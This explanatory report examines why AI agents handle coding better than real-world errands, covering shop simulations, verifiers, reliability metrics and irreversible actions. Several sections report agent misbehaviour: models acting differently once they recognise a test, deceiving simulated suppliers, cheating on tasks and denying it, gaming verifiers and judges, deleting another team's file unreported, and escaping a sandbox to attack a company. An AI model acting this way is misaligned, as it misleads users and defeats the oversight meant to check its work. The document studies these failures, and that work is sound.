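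The best score so far is $16,484, by Gemini 4 Carbon, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at $15,515, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Agents now have little trouble keeping a simulated shop in profit, but they run it far from perfectly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, though that figure doesn't come from a person playing. The best agent makes roughly a quarter of that.

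The simulation differs from reality most obviously in its customers. Simulated sales depend on the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, so an agent with a well-stocked machine never has to persuade anyone to come. The live businesses struggled to attract customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, researchers gave an agent a working iPhone app and 24 hours to grow it. The agent made several legitimate changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. This was a single run, but the same model did both the coding and the selling on the same day.

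An agent may also recognize that the world is simulated. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, with $9,628. According to Andon Labs, as reported by 新智元, the model recognized that it was in a test and recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a possible exam question. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution, since the model also haggled badly and lost track of things.

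In other tests, the same model seems to behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from one task. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released alongside Fable 5.2, Anthropic's own audit found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behavior changed. Until someone measures that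 change, it's hard to know how far good behavior in a simulation carries over to live work.

A simulation can also reward conduct that would cause trouble outside it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) describes how all three models deceived their simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments under a written policy. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so a model trained on it could learn to cheat suppliers as well as run a shop. A real supplier might stop delivering or go to court.

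### Project Vend and other real shops

In Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly the same job in a real shop. They named it Claudius and told it to run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office at a profit. It could take notes, search the web, set prices and talk to customers on the office chat system, according to Willison, in *Project Vend*. It lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, The Decoder reports.

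The second phase went better. The shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, got customer-tracking software, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder adds that people could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal errors. Wall Street Journal reporters got a similar machine to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

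It isn't clear what made the second phase profitable. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles arrived together. Anthropic also kept changing the set-up throughout. Causes are hard to isolate in any real shop because nobody can rerun the same months with only the model changed. By contrast, Andon Labs can run Vending-Bench 2 five times from the same starting point and average the results.

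Real shops are still useful for improving simulated ones. Andon Labs based the cheating suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands in Vending-Bench 2 on its experience with real vending machines. A simulation built this way mostly contains problems that somebody has already met or thought of, so its developers have to keep correcting it based on live use.

In a later experiment, which began in April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human baristas and a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by mid-May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on one-off setup costs. The agent arranged the electricity, hired staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it ordered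 bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent forgot its earlier orders once they dropped out of its working memory. If so, more feedback would not have helped much, because the agent would have forgotten that too.

### Public code and developers who use their own tools

Coding agents may also be ahead for reasons other than feedback. Haldar's *Coding Agents Are Outliers* lists two alongside it. The internet is full of code and of writing about how programmers test, review and debug it. The people who build AI models are also programmers, so they use their own coding agents all day and notice their faults.

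The abundance of public code probably matters a great deal, partly because it raises the success rate at which a model starts training on rewards. A model that has read millions of bug fixes may start at 10% instead of 0.1%, and it then produces about one useful group per 14 attempts instead of one per 1,000. A model therefore learns more from the same rewards when the work is well documented.

The supply of public code explains less of the gap between coding agents and agents that run everyday errands. Haldar contrasts programming with fields such as drug discovery and energy, where much of the expertise is in people's heads. But most adults can order groceries or change a flight, and the web is full of instructions. The web has few click-by-click records of people doing these tasks, because they do them in private accounts. Developers can pay for such records, as OpenAI did when it had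 human trainers demonstrate tasks for Operator. Training on code also seems to help with other work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* cites a study by Aryabumi and colleagues in which adding code to the training data improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%.

The point about developers is harder to test, and Haldar offers no measurements. AI researchers book flights and file expenses, the kind of work personal agents do, only a few times a month, whereas a fault in a coding agent interrupts them within the hour. Their complaints are feedback that reaches the company and shapes the next model.

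Comparing tasks within software can help separate the explanations, since public code is plentiful and the developers are all programmers. Brooker compares a website with a storage engine, the part of a database that reads and writes the data. He thinks a model working without feedback does better on the website. In the long run, though, he expects the storage engine to be easier, because software can check it against a fairly simple specification, while only people can judge whether a website is pleasant to use. If this prediction proves right, feedback will have outweighed the other advantages.

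The 2026 benchmark scores also weakly support the feedback explanation. Agents improved about as fast outside code as in it on tests that were mostly graded by programs. If public code or developers' own use were the main cause of coding's lead, coding scores should have pulled further ahead. The evidence is weak because companies may have collected more demonstrations over the same period, and because agents often do office tasks by writing code.

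Progress on the Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with scarce feedback. People judge the index's freelance projects, so feedback should be slow and expensive, yet the best score more than doubled between two successive Claude models. Developers may have found ways to turn human or model judgments into useful rewards, or skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to freelance work. Carryover would be better news for personal agents, because they could then improve at errands without practicing on real merchants.

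## Checking whether a real task was done

In 2025 two AI researchers separately argued that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check. Jason Wei wrote in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argued that a model can practice a task if it can start each attempt afresh, make many attempts and have a program score each one. Real-world errands are slow to repeat and hard to restart. They are also hard to score, partly because the person who gave the instruction is often the only one who knows what a good result would be.

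### The verifier's law

Wei points out that doing a task and checking it can take very different amounts of effort. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. For some tasks, checking is harder than doing. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem immediately, and a programmer with thorough tests can check a solution without reading it.

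Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to the checkout bug and the cancelled flight.

| Condition | Checkout bug | Cancelled flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, the developer gave the right total | Only once the parent has said what she wants |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes, if a test covers the bug | Reading an itinerary is quick, but some errors appear only in the airline's records |
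| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes, on copies of the project | Not without buying many tickets |
| The check closely tracks quality | Fairly closely | Loosely, since a wrong booking also produces a confirmation page |
| Solutions can be ranked | By the share of tests passed | By price and arrival time, which each family weighs differently |

The parent could spot most mistakes in a booking in a minute or two. But a training program has no record of what she wants, and she can't be consulted thousands of times.

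The law fits the early lead of coding agents well, but Wei's main evidence for it is weaker than it looks. He points out that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular. The famous benchmarks would therefore be easy to verify whether or not the law was true, and they can't show how quickly AI improved at other tasks.

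Developers also had a commercial reason to concentrate on code, besides the ease of checking it. In an April 2026 post, also quoted by Willison, Karpathy said coding agents had progressed dramatically because programs can score their work and because business customers value it more, which leads AI companies to assign most of their people to it. Both have been true of coding all along, so we can't tell from its progress how much each one mattered.

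Karpathy expects progress on tasks that no program can score to depend on imitating people or on skills carrying over from other tasks. His 2025 post, as copied on MarketNews, lists tasks that combine "real-world knowledge, state, context and common sense" among those that lag. Rebooking a family's flights is a fair example. But if a lot of skill carries over, as the rise on the Remote Labor Index suggests, the law could describe training correctly and still predict poorly what agents can do.

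### What a good verifier needs

Checking can be difficult in code too. Wei's examples include a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which he says any layperson can check quickly. A layperson can see whether the photos load but is unlikely to notice if strangers can open private ones.

In June 2026 the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models went further. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that coding agents can now produce complex solutions more easily than anyone can reliably check them. It judges verifiers by three criteria:

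- Scalability: whether the verifier is cheap enough to score the huge number of attempts that training needs.
- Faithfulness: how much of what the user wanted the score reflects.
- Robustness: whether the score stays accurate on unusual work, and on work by a model that training is pushing to exploit the verifier's flaws.

Most verifiers meet only two of the three requirements of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Test suites are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a model in training can learn to fool them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them.

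Robustness is easy to overlook because a verifier can work well until an agent is trained against it. A check that correctly judges 99% of ordinary attempts may still have a gap, and training rewards any attempt that exploits it, even by accident.

### Tests and state checks

A state check compares the final contents of a system with the contents a correct solution would leave. A test suite does a similar job for software. Both take effort to write but almost none to run, so developers rely on them for most training and most benchmarks. However, a state check needs access to the system's records, which developers normally have only on a replica. It also covers only what its author thought to list.

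METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, is early evidence of how much tests leave out. METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

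METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the average task originally took.

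The sample is tiny, the model is old, and the two projects have unusually strict standards. METR's reviewers also had to guess what the maintainers would accept. Current agents would surely do better, but a test of what a function returns still doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the code.

An agent can also do what the user asked and still fail the test, because the test doesn't match the task. The Qwen Team built training tasks from past changes to public projects and found some with instructions that were only a few words long or referred to private chat messages. Some tests checked functions that the instructions never mentioned, and some required the agent to reproduce a typo.

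Tests and state checks also don't show how the agent got its result. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of an agent on SWE-bench Verified that can copy the fix from a newer version of the project if it can reach one.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run to measure how much cheating inflates scores. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of banned behaviors and a warning of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the anti-cheating prompt made cheating more common in four models.

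Agents can take similar shortcuts on errands. If a state check only confirms that a refund reached the customer's account, the agent passes even if it got the refund by falsely claiming a death in the family.

The Qwen Team tried to fix the problem by checking how agents reached a result as well as the result itself. It had found that agents looked up ready-made solutions in only 4% of training attempts. But 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts, so training on test results alone would encourage the habit. The team then trained one model on test results alone and another with a monitor. The monitor checked the log of every attempt for warning signs, such as a search for the original fix, and reduced the reward if it found any. A reviewing agent periodically looked for new tricks, and the researchers added them to the monitor's list.

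Across three versions of SWE-bench, the monitor reduced the average share of attempts that passed the tests with a flagged shortcut from 28.57% to 0.56%. The average share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

The raw scores on SWE-bench Verified were misleading. The model without a monitor passed 78% of the time and the monitored model 66%, counting both flagged and unflagged passes. Anyone comparing only these scores would have chosen the first model, even though it had used a flagged shortcut in more than half of its passes.

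One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers used the same monitor to train the model and to measure its improvement, so a trick the monitor missed would count as honest work. The method could still work for personal agents, since they also leave logs. A monitor could penalize an agent for lying to a merchant even when the refund arrives.

### Model judges

Model judges can assess qualities that nobody knows how to write as a test, such as tact, and they cost only computing time.

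The Qwen Team tested model judges on 671 web-design tasks, using checklists with an average of 26 items. The judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement). But in head-to-head comparisons of individual results, they agreed with people only 34–41% of the time. That may be good enough for a leaderboard, where errors average out over hundreds of tasks, but training requires a reliable score for each attempt.

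Judges that looked only at source code and static screenshots were also easy to exploit. During training, the model learned to write longer code because length raised its score. The researchers then switched to a system that opens the page in a browser, clicks through it and gives the judge a recording. After that, the model did better on new tasks and its code stopped growing. For an agent that books flights, the equivalent would be to look up the booking on the airline's site instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

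The Qwen Team used an agent to judge whole software projects. It often approved plausible code without running it, or tested small parts of a program when the whole program didn't start. Sometimes it repaired the bugs before grading the work, or explained away a failing test. As the researchers refined the judge's prompt, the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four solutions rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, but it dropped to 59.6% when they added a long list of further rules.

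### Users and experts

Users know best what they wanted, and their replies often show whether they got it. The Qwen Team collected about 125,000 records of senior engineers at its company working with a coding assistant. A model then labeled each reply from the engineers as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's latest work. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Satisfied engineers mostly just moved on to the next request.

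The researchers trained a model to make the praised responses more likely and the criticized ones less likely. On an internal benchmark of software tasks, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for a model trained on the same conversations without the reactions. That 13.3-point gain was the largest of five, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified was 5.6 points.

This is good evidence that users' reactions can train a coding agent, but reactions from people who delegate errands would probably be less useful. Engineers can run the code before they reply, and they work with the assistant for hours. Someone whose agent has bought plane tickets may say nothing until the day of travel, either because they are happy with the tickets or because they haven't noticed a misspelled name.

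Users who notice a problem may not be able to say what caused it. In *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a coding agent wrote scripts to draw a 3D scene with a house, trees and cars, and one person commented on the pictures without seeing the code. The agent never got the whole scene right in 30 runs, which covered three levels of detail in the instructions.

In the clearest case, the script treated the ground as an obstacle. Every tree touched the ground, so the script couldn't place any and ran out of time. The person saw only that trees and cars were missing, and told the agent. The agent rewrote the script, but the new version ignored the house when checking for collisions, so objects overlapped it. When the person complained about the overlap, the agent brought back the original bug. When the researchers told the agent to leave the ground out of the collision check, it succeeded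 within three rounds in all three further tests.

The study used one evaluator and one family of models, so it shows only that this can happen. It could easily happen with errands, though. A parent who complains that the tickets cost too much can't tell whether the agent misread the fare, added bags or searched the wrong dates.

An expert can inspect the work behind a result, as METR's reviewers did, and is hard to fool, but expert review takes a lot of time. In the refund example, a model with a 1% success rate needed about 104,000 attempts. If an expert spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take more than 17,000 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work. At a 50% success rate, they would take about eight months. Experts also don't know a stranger's preferences. A travel agent could confirm that a ticket is valid and fairly priced without knowing that the parent would have paid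 double to avoid a night flight.

### How verifier errors affect training

A verifier can seem accurate and still reward many failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 200 of 1,000 episodes and fails in the other 800. If the verifier passes 90% of the successes and mistakenly passes 10% of the failures, it rewards 180 successes and 80 failures. Failures then make up 31% of the episodes it rewards.

In general, if p is the true success rate, r the share of successes that the verifier recognizes and f the share of failures that it passes:

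share of rewarded episodes that are failures = f(1 − p) ÷ [rp + f(1 − p)]

With the same verifier, the result depends heavily on how good the agent is:

| True success rate | Episodes rewarded | Failures among rewarded episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10.8% | 92% |
| 5% | 14% | 68% |
| 20% | 26% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 74% | 3% |

So the tasks that agents are worst at need the most accurate verifiers. To keep failures below 10% of rewarded episodes, this verifier could pass at most 2.5% of failed attempts if the agent truly succeeds 20% of the time, and only 0.1% if it succeeds 1% of the time.

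A model can still learn from a noisy verifier if the errors are random. Suppose the verifier rewards 90% of true successes and 10% of failures. Better work still gets more reward on average, so the model learns, but more slowly. Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the verifier also always passes one kind of failure, such as an email telling the customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't. An agent that always sends this email receives the reward every time, while an agent that always gets the refund receives the reward only 90% of the time, so training favors the false email.

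Error rates like these are realistic, at least for older judges. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù and colleagues compared 12 model judges with human reviewers on 1,302 attempts at web tasks. No judge was right more than about 70% of the time when it called an attempt successful. Programs that checked for fixed answers rejected many attempts that the reviewers accepted.

Some benchmarks rewarded agents for doing nothing. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 after finding faults of this kind in well-known tests. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, an agent that returned empty replies scored 38%. In many tasks, the correct outcome was to refuse the customer's request and leave the database unchanged, so an agent could pass by doing nothing.

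Live websites have no answer key, so testers depend on people or model judges. Online-Mind2Web, from 2025, covers 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and its model judge agreed with people about 85% of the time. Human reviewers found that the best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed about 61% of the tasks, while developers were reporting scores near 90% on WebVoyager. Test makers fix faults once someone finds them, as XLANG Lab did with OSWorld-Verified.

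### When a valid purchase is the wrong one

In November 2026 the payments company Visa published a test of whether AI agents buy what people want. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that 22 agents each made 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Their customers were also AI agents. Visa gave each customer a list of needs, which for a television might include support for a child's game console, a 30-day return window and the Dolby Vision picture format. The customer volunteered some needs and withheld others, as a person might, so the shopping agent had to find out the rest within a reasonable time.

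The agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The best two, which used Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, reached 82%. A Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. The five most expensive models averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%.

The individual scores all fit a whole number of trips out of 45, but none fits a whole number out of 15, so Visa may have run 15 trips for each product. Even with 45 trips, chance could easily explain a six-point difference between two agents.

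Some failed trips ended without a suitable suggestion, so wrong purchases make up less than 43% of the total. A wrong purchase, such as a television without Dolby Vision, can still be a valid order. The shop can deliver it, the payment can clear, and a check of the shop's records would find nothing wrong. Visa could mark such an order as a failure only because it had written down the shopper's needs beforehand.

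Real shoppers don't come with a list, and Roberts notes that they often aren't certain what they want. Some of their needs may occur to them only when the wrong product arrives. An agent could write a list and ask the shopper to confirm it before buying anything. That would catch some mistakes but miss any need that neither of them thought of.

A developer could also train agents on this kind of set-up. Thousands of simulated shoppers with hidden lists would provide rewards, quickly and at low cost, for asking good questions, a skill personal agents badly need. This would help agents serve real people better only if the simulated shoppers hid the same sorts of things that people do. Visa's results cover only the choice of product, and it is still unclear who would be liable for a wrong purchase.

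### Cheating and false reports

Most people who delegate an errand will rely on the agent's own report, at least at first. That report can be wrong because the agent is mistaken, like the Odoo agents that almost always reported success, or because the agent took a shortcut and hid it.

*Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a coding task that tests for the second kind. The agent has to make a dashboard chart draw in less than 150 milliseconds without changing how it looks. A script in the project measures the chart's speed and appearance, but the automatic checks on submitted code don't. An agent that can't meet both requirements can therefore cheat by marking the work ready for review anyway.

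The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

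| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rate may be no higher than Sol's or nearly as high as Neon's. But chance can't explain the difference between 1% and 50%. Developers evidently have a lot of control over how often their agents cheat, and the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that at least one developer is making progress.

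These rates depend on how tempting the scenarios are, so they don't predict how often an agent will cheat on a real errand. Fable 5.2 cheated far more often in peralice's test. The rates also combine false reports with other kinds of misconduct, so an agent that cheats openly can get the same score as one that conceals it.

Asking an agent whether it did a task is no substitute for checking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Later models may be more honest, and cybersecurity tasks are a special case because they require the agent to look for ways around a barrier.

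Agents have also taken extreme steps to get past a verifier. That same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Training can make false reports more common if the verifier relies on the agent's own account of its work. A judge that reads an agent's closing summary will tend to give higher scores to summaries that sound complete, and the model will learn to write them that way. Developers can avoid this in a sandbox, where they know what really happened, by scoring the result separately and rewarding the agent for admitting a failure. This is harder on a live errand because often nobody knows the result until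 later.

Users are better off with evidence that the agent didn't write. The parent can type the booking reference into the airline's site, which takes a minute and would show a missing booking, a wrong date or a misspelled name. But she has to do this for every booking, and the check won't show that a cheaper flight left an hour earlier.

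## Errors that add up and cannot be undone

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong, and on live systems some mistakes are permanent.

### How small error rates grow

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete it 99% of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

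Agents do much better if they notice their mistakes. An agent that catches and repairs nine in ten errors leaves only one step in 1,000 wrong, so it completes the 100 steps about 90% of the time. In general, if e is the error rate per step, c the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and n the number of steps:

chance of success = [1 − e(1 − c)]^n

With an error rate of 1%:

| Errors caught and repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
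| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Catching and fixing 90% of errors helps as much as making a tenth as many. Error messages and tests help coding agents catch many of their errors, but agents running errands get less of this help. They may also be unable to fix the errors they do catch. For example, an agent that notices just after paying that it booked seats for the wrong date may be too late to save the task.

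### Why errors come in clusters

The 37% is only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent. Some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent doing 100-step tasks makes no mistakes on nine out of ten, but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it completes 90% of the tasks. Compounding an average error rate over many steps may therefore underestimate how often an agent succeeds.

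One mistake in a task often leads to others. An agent that misreads a date will search for flights on the wrong day, book one, put it in the calendar and email the grandparents about it. The later mistakes don't lower the success rate, because the task had already failed at the first one, but they leave more to clean up.

An agent can also repeat a mistake when it checks its own work: if it misread the date when booking, it may misread it again during the review. A second or third attempt may fail for the same reason. When millions of people use the same model, a single fault can affect many of them on the same day, whereas a careless human assistant usually affects only one employer.

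### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at the same task. The probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts is called pass@k, and the probability that it succeeds in all k is called pass^k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.2^8, or 99.9997%. Its pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 17%.

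| Success rate per attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 83% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 99.9997% | 17% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 66% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

Clustering matters here too. If the agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both measures are 80%.

In coding, developers can take advantage of pass@k by running, say, eight copies of the agent in separate sandboxes, testing each result, keeping one that passes and deleting the others. This takes eight times as much computing, but customers never see the failed attempts. The true success rate is lower than pass@8 because some wrong solutions pass the tests. If the tests accept every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones, about 2.4% of the accepted solutions are wrong when 80% of attempts succeed, and about 29% are wrong when 20% succeed.

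An agent that tries eight times to buy a plane ticket could end up buying eight tickets. It can still draft eight itineraries and pick the best, but it has no test suite to help it choose, and it can pay only once. Its user needs every payment and message to be right, which is much closer to pass^k, though the comparison is loose because pass^k describes repeats of one task and people's errands vary. At 99% reliability per errand, an agent completes 50 errands without a mistake 61% of the time. To raise that to 90%, it could make only about one mistake in 475 errands.

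### τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the company Sierra's test of customer service agents, introduced the measure pass^k. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while it uses tools to look up or change records. The state of the database at the end of the conversation determines whether the agent succeeded. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, the retail part has 115 tasks, such as returns, exchanges and changes of address, in a fictional shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders.

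Testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k for the task by dividing the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or about 54%. They then average these estimates over all tasks.

In 2024, even leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Researchers have since extended the test. τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, adds 114 telecom tasks and lets the customer act too, as a caller to technical support might. Another extension, τ-trait, gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds telehealth.

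### How reliable newer agents are

The most thorough newer results come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

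Their 12 metrics cover four aspects of reliability:

- Consistency: whether five runs of the same task end the same way, take similar actions and cost about the same.
- Robustness: whether the agent still succeeds when 20% of tool calls fail, when data arrives in a different format, or when someone rewords the instruction.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures.
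- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

To measure whether runs end the same way, the researchers calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and average the results. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. Both have the same accuracy, but the first is far easier to use because people can learn which tasks not to give it. With only five runs per task, the scores are slightly too high. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task should score 0, but would average 0.2 by chance.

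Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. All the models had low outcome consistency, meaning they often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. They mostly handled failed tool calls, but many did worse when someone reworded the instruction. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so they vary more between runs.

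Newer models gave more accurate estimates of how often they succeed, but on GAIA they got no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Such an agent might correctly report that it gets 80% of bookings right but be unable to tell its user which ones to check.

The overall score makes agents look somewhat worse than they would to users, because two-thirds of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes the same route and spends the same amount each time. A parent with a cancelled flight doesn't mind whether the agent opens her calendar or her email first. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and the latest Claude models. But outcome consistency, which does matter to users, was low too.

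Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tests. The argument that reliability will take care of itself as agents improve has some force for easy errands, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task already scores 0.96 for outcome consistency. The harm that the remaining 1% of attempts can do then matters most.

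Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that coding assistants succeeded early because a person reviews the code before it takes effect, so an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

### What can be undone

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, adds recoverability to the qualities that testers should measure in agents that act on outside systems. It notes that most of these agents' failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose someone delegates five errands a week, 1% go wrong, and one in 20 of those mistakes is permanent. That person would see two or three mistakes a year and have about a 12% chance of at least one permanent mistake. A company with a million such users would be responsible for about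 130,000 permanent mistakes a year.

An agent can fully reverse some actions, such as editing a file under version control, adding an item to a shopping basket or creating a calendar entry that nobody has seen. Other actions can only be compensated for. A shop may refund a purchase, but the buyer has lost time and perhaps a fee. An agent can send an apology after emailing the wrong person, but that person has still read the email. Some actions can't be reversed or compensated for, such as revealing a secret, missing a legal deadline or deleting the only copy of a photo.

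The same action can also become harder to undo over time. A hotel may cancel a booking for free until six in the evening and charge the full price afterwards. An agent can't always tell from the software whether the action it is about to take can be undone. In τ-bench's retail part, seven of the 15 tools change the database, so a developer could easily put extra checks on those seven. But in computer use, a mouse click might open a menu or send a rent payment.

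Engineers have several ways to make actions safer, and most of them work better for software than for errands.

| Safeguard | How it works | Where it is unavailable or weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | The agent prepares an email or order, and a person sends it | Nobody is there to read it, or the last seat sells while it waits |
| Dry run | The system shows what a command would do without doing it | Most shopping and booking sites have no such mode |
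| Delay | The system holds the action for a while so that someone can cancel it | Instant payments, live conversations, urgent bookings |
| Backup | A separate copy allows someone to restore lost data | Other people's systems, recent changes, and any backup the agent can delete |
| Compensating transaction | A second action offsets the first, as a refund offsets a payment | Non-refundable purchases, leaked information, a merchant who refuses |

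Compensating transactions work best when the agent leaves the steps it can't undo until last. Suppose a family needs a non-refundable flight, plus a hotel and an airport transfer that can both be cancelled for free. The agent should reserve the hotel and the transfer first, then buy the flight. If the flight sells out, it can cancel the other two. If it buys the flight first and then finds no hotel, the family can't get a refund on the tickets. Cancellations can also fail, so the agent has to check that they went through.

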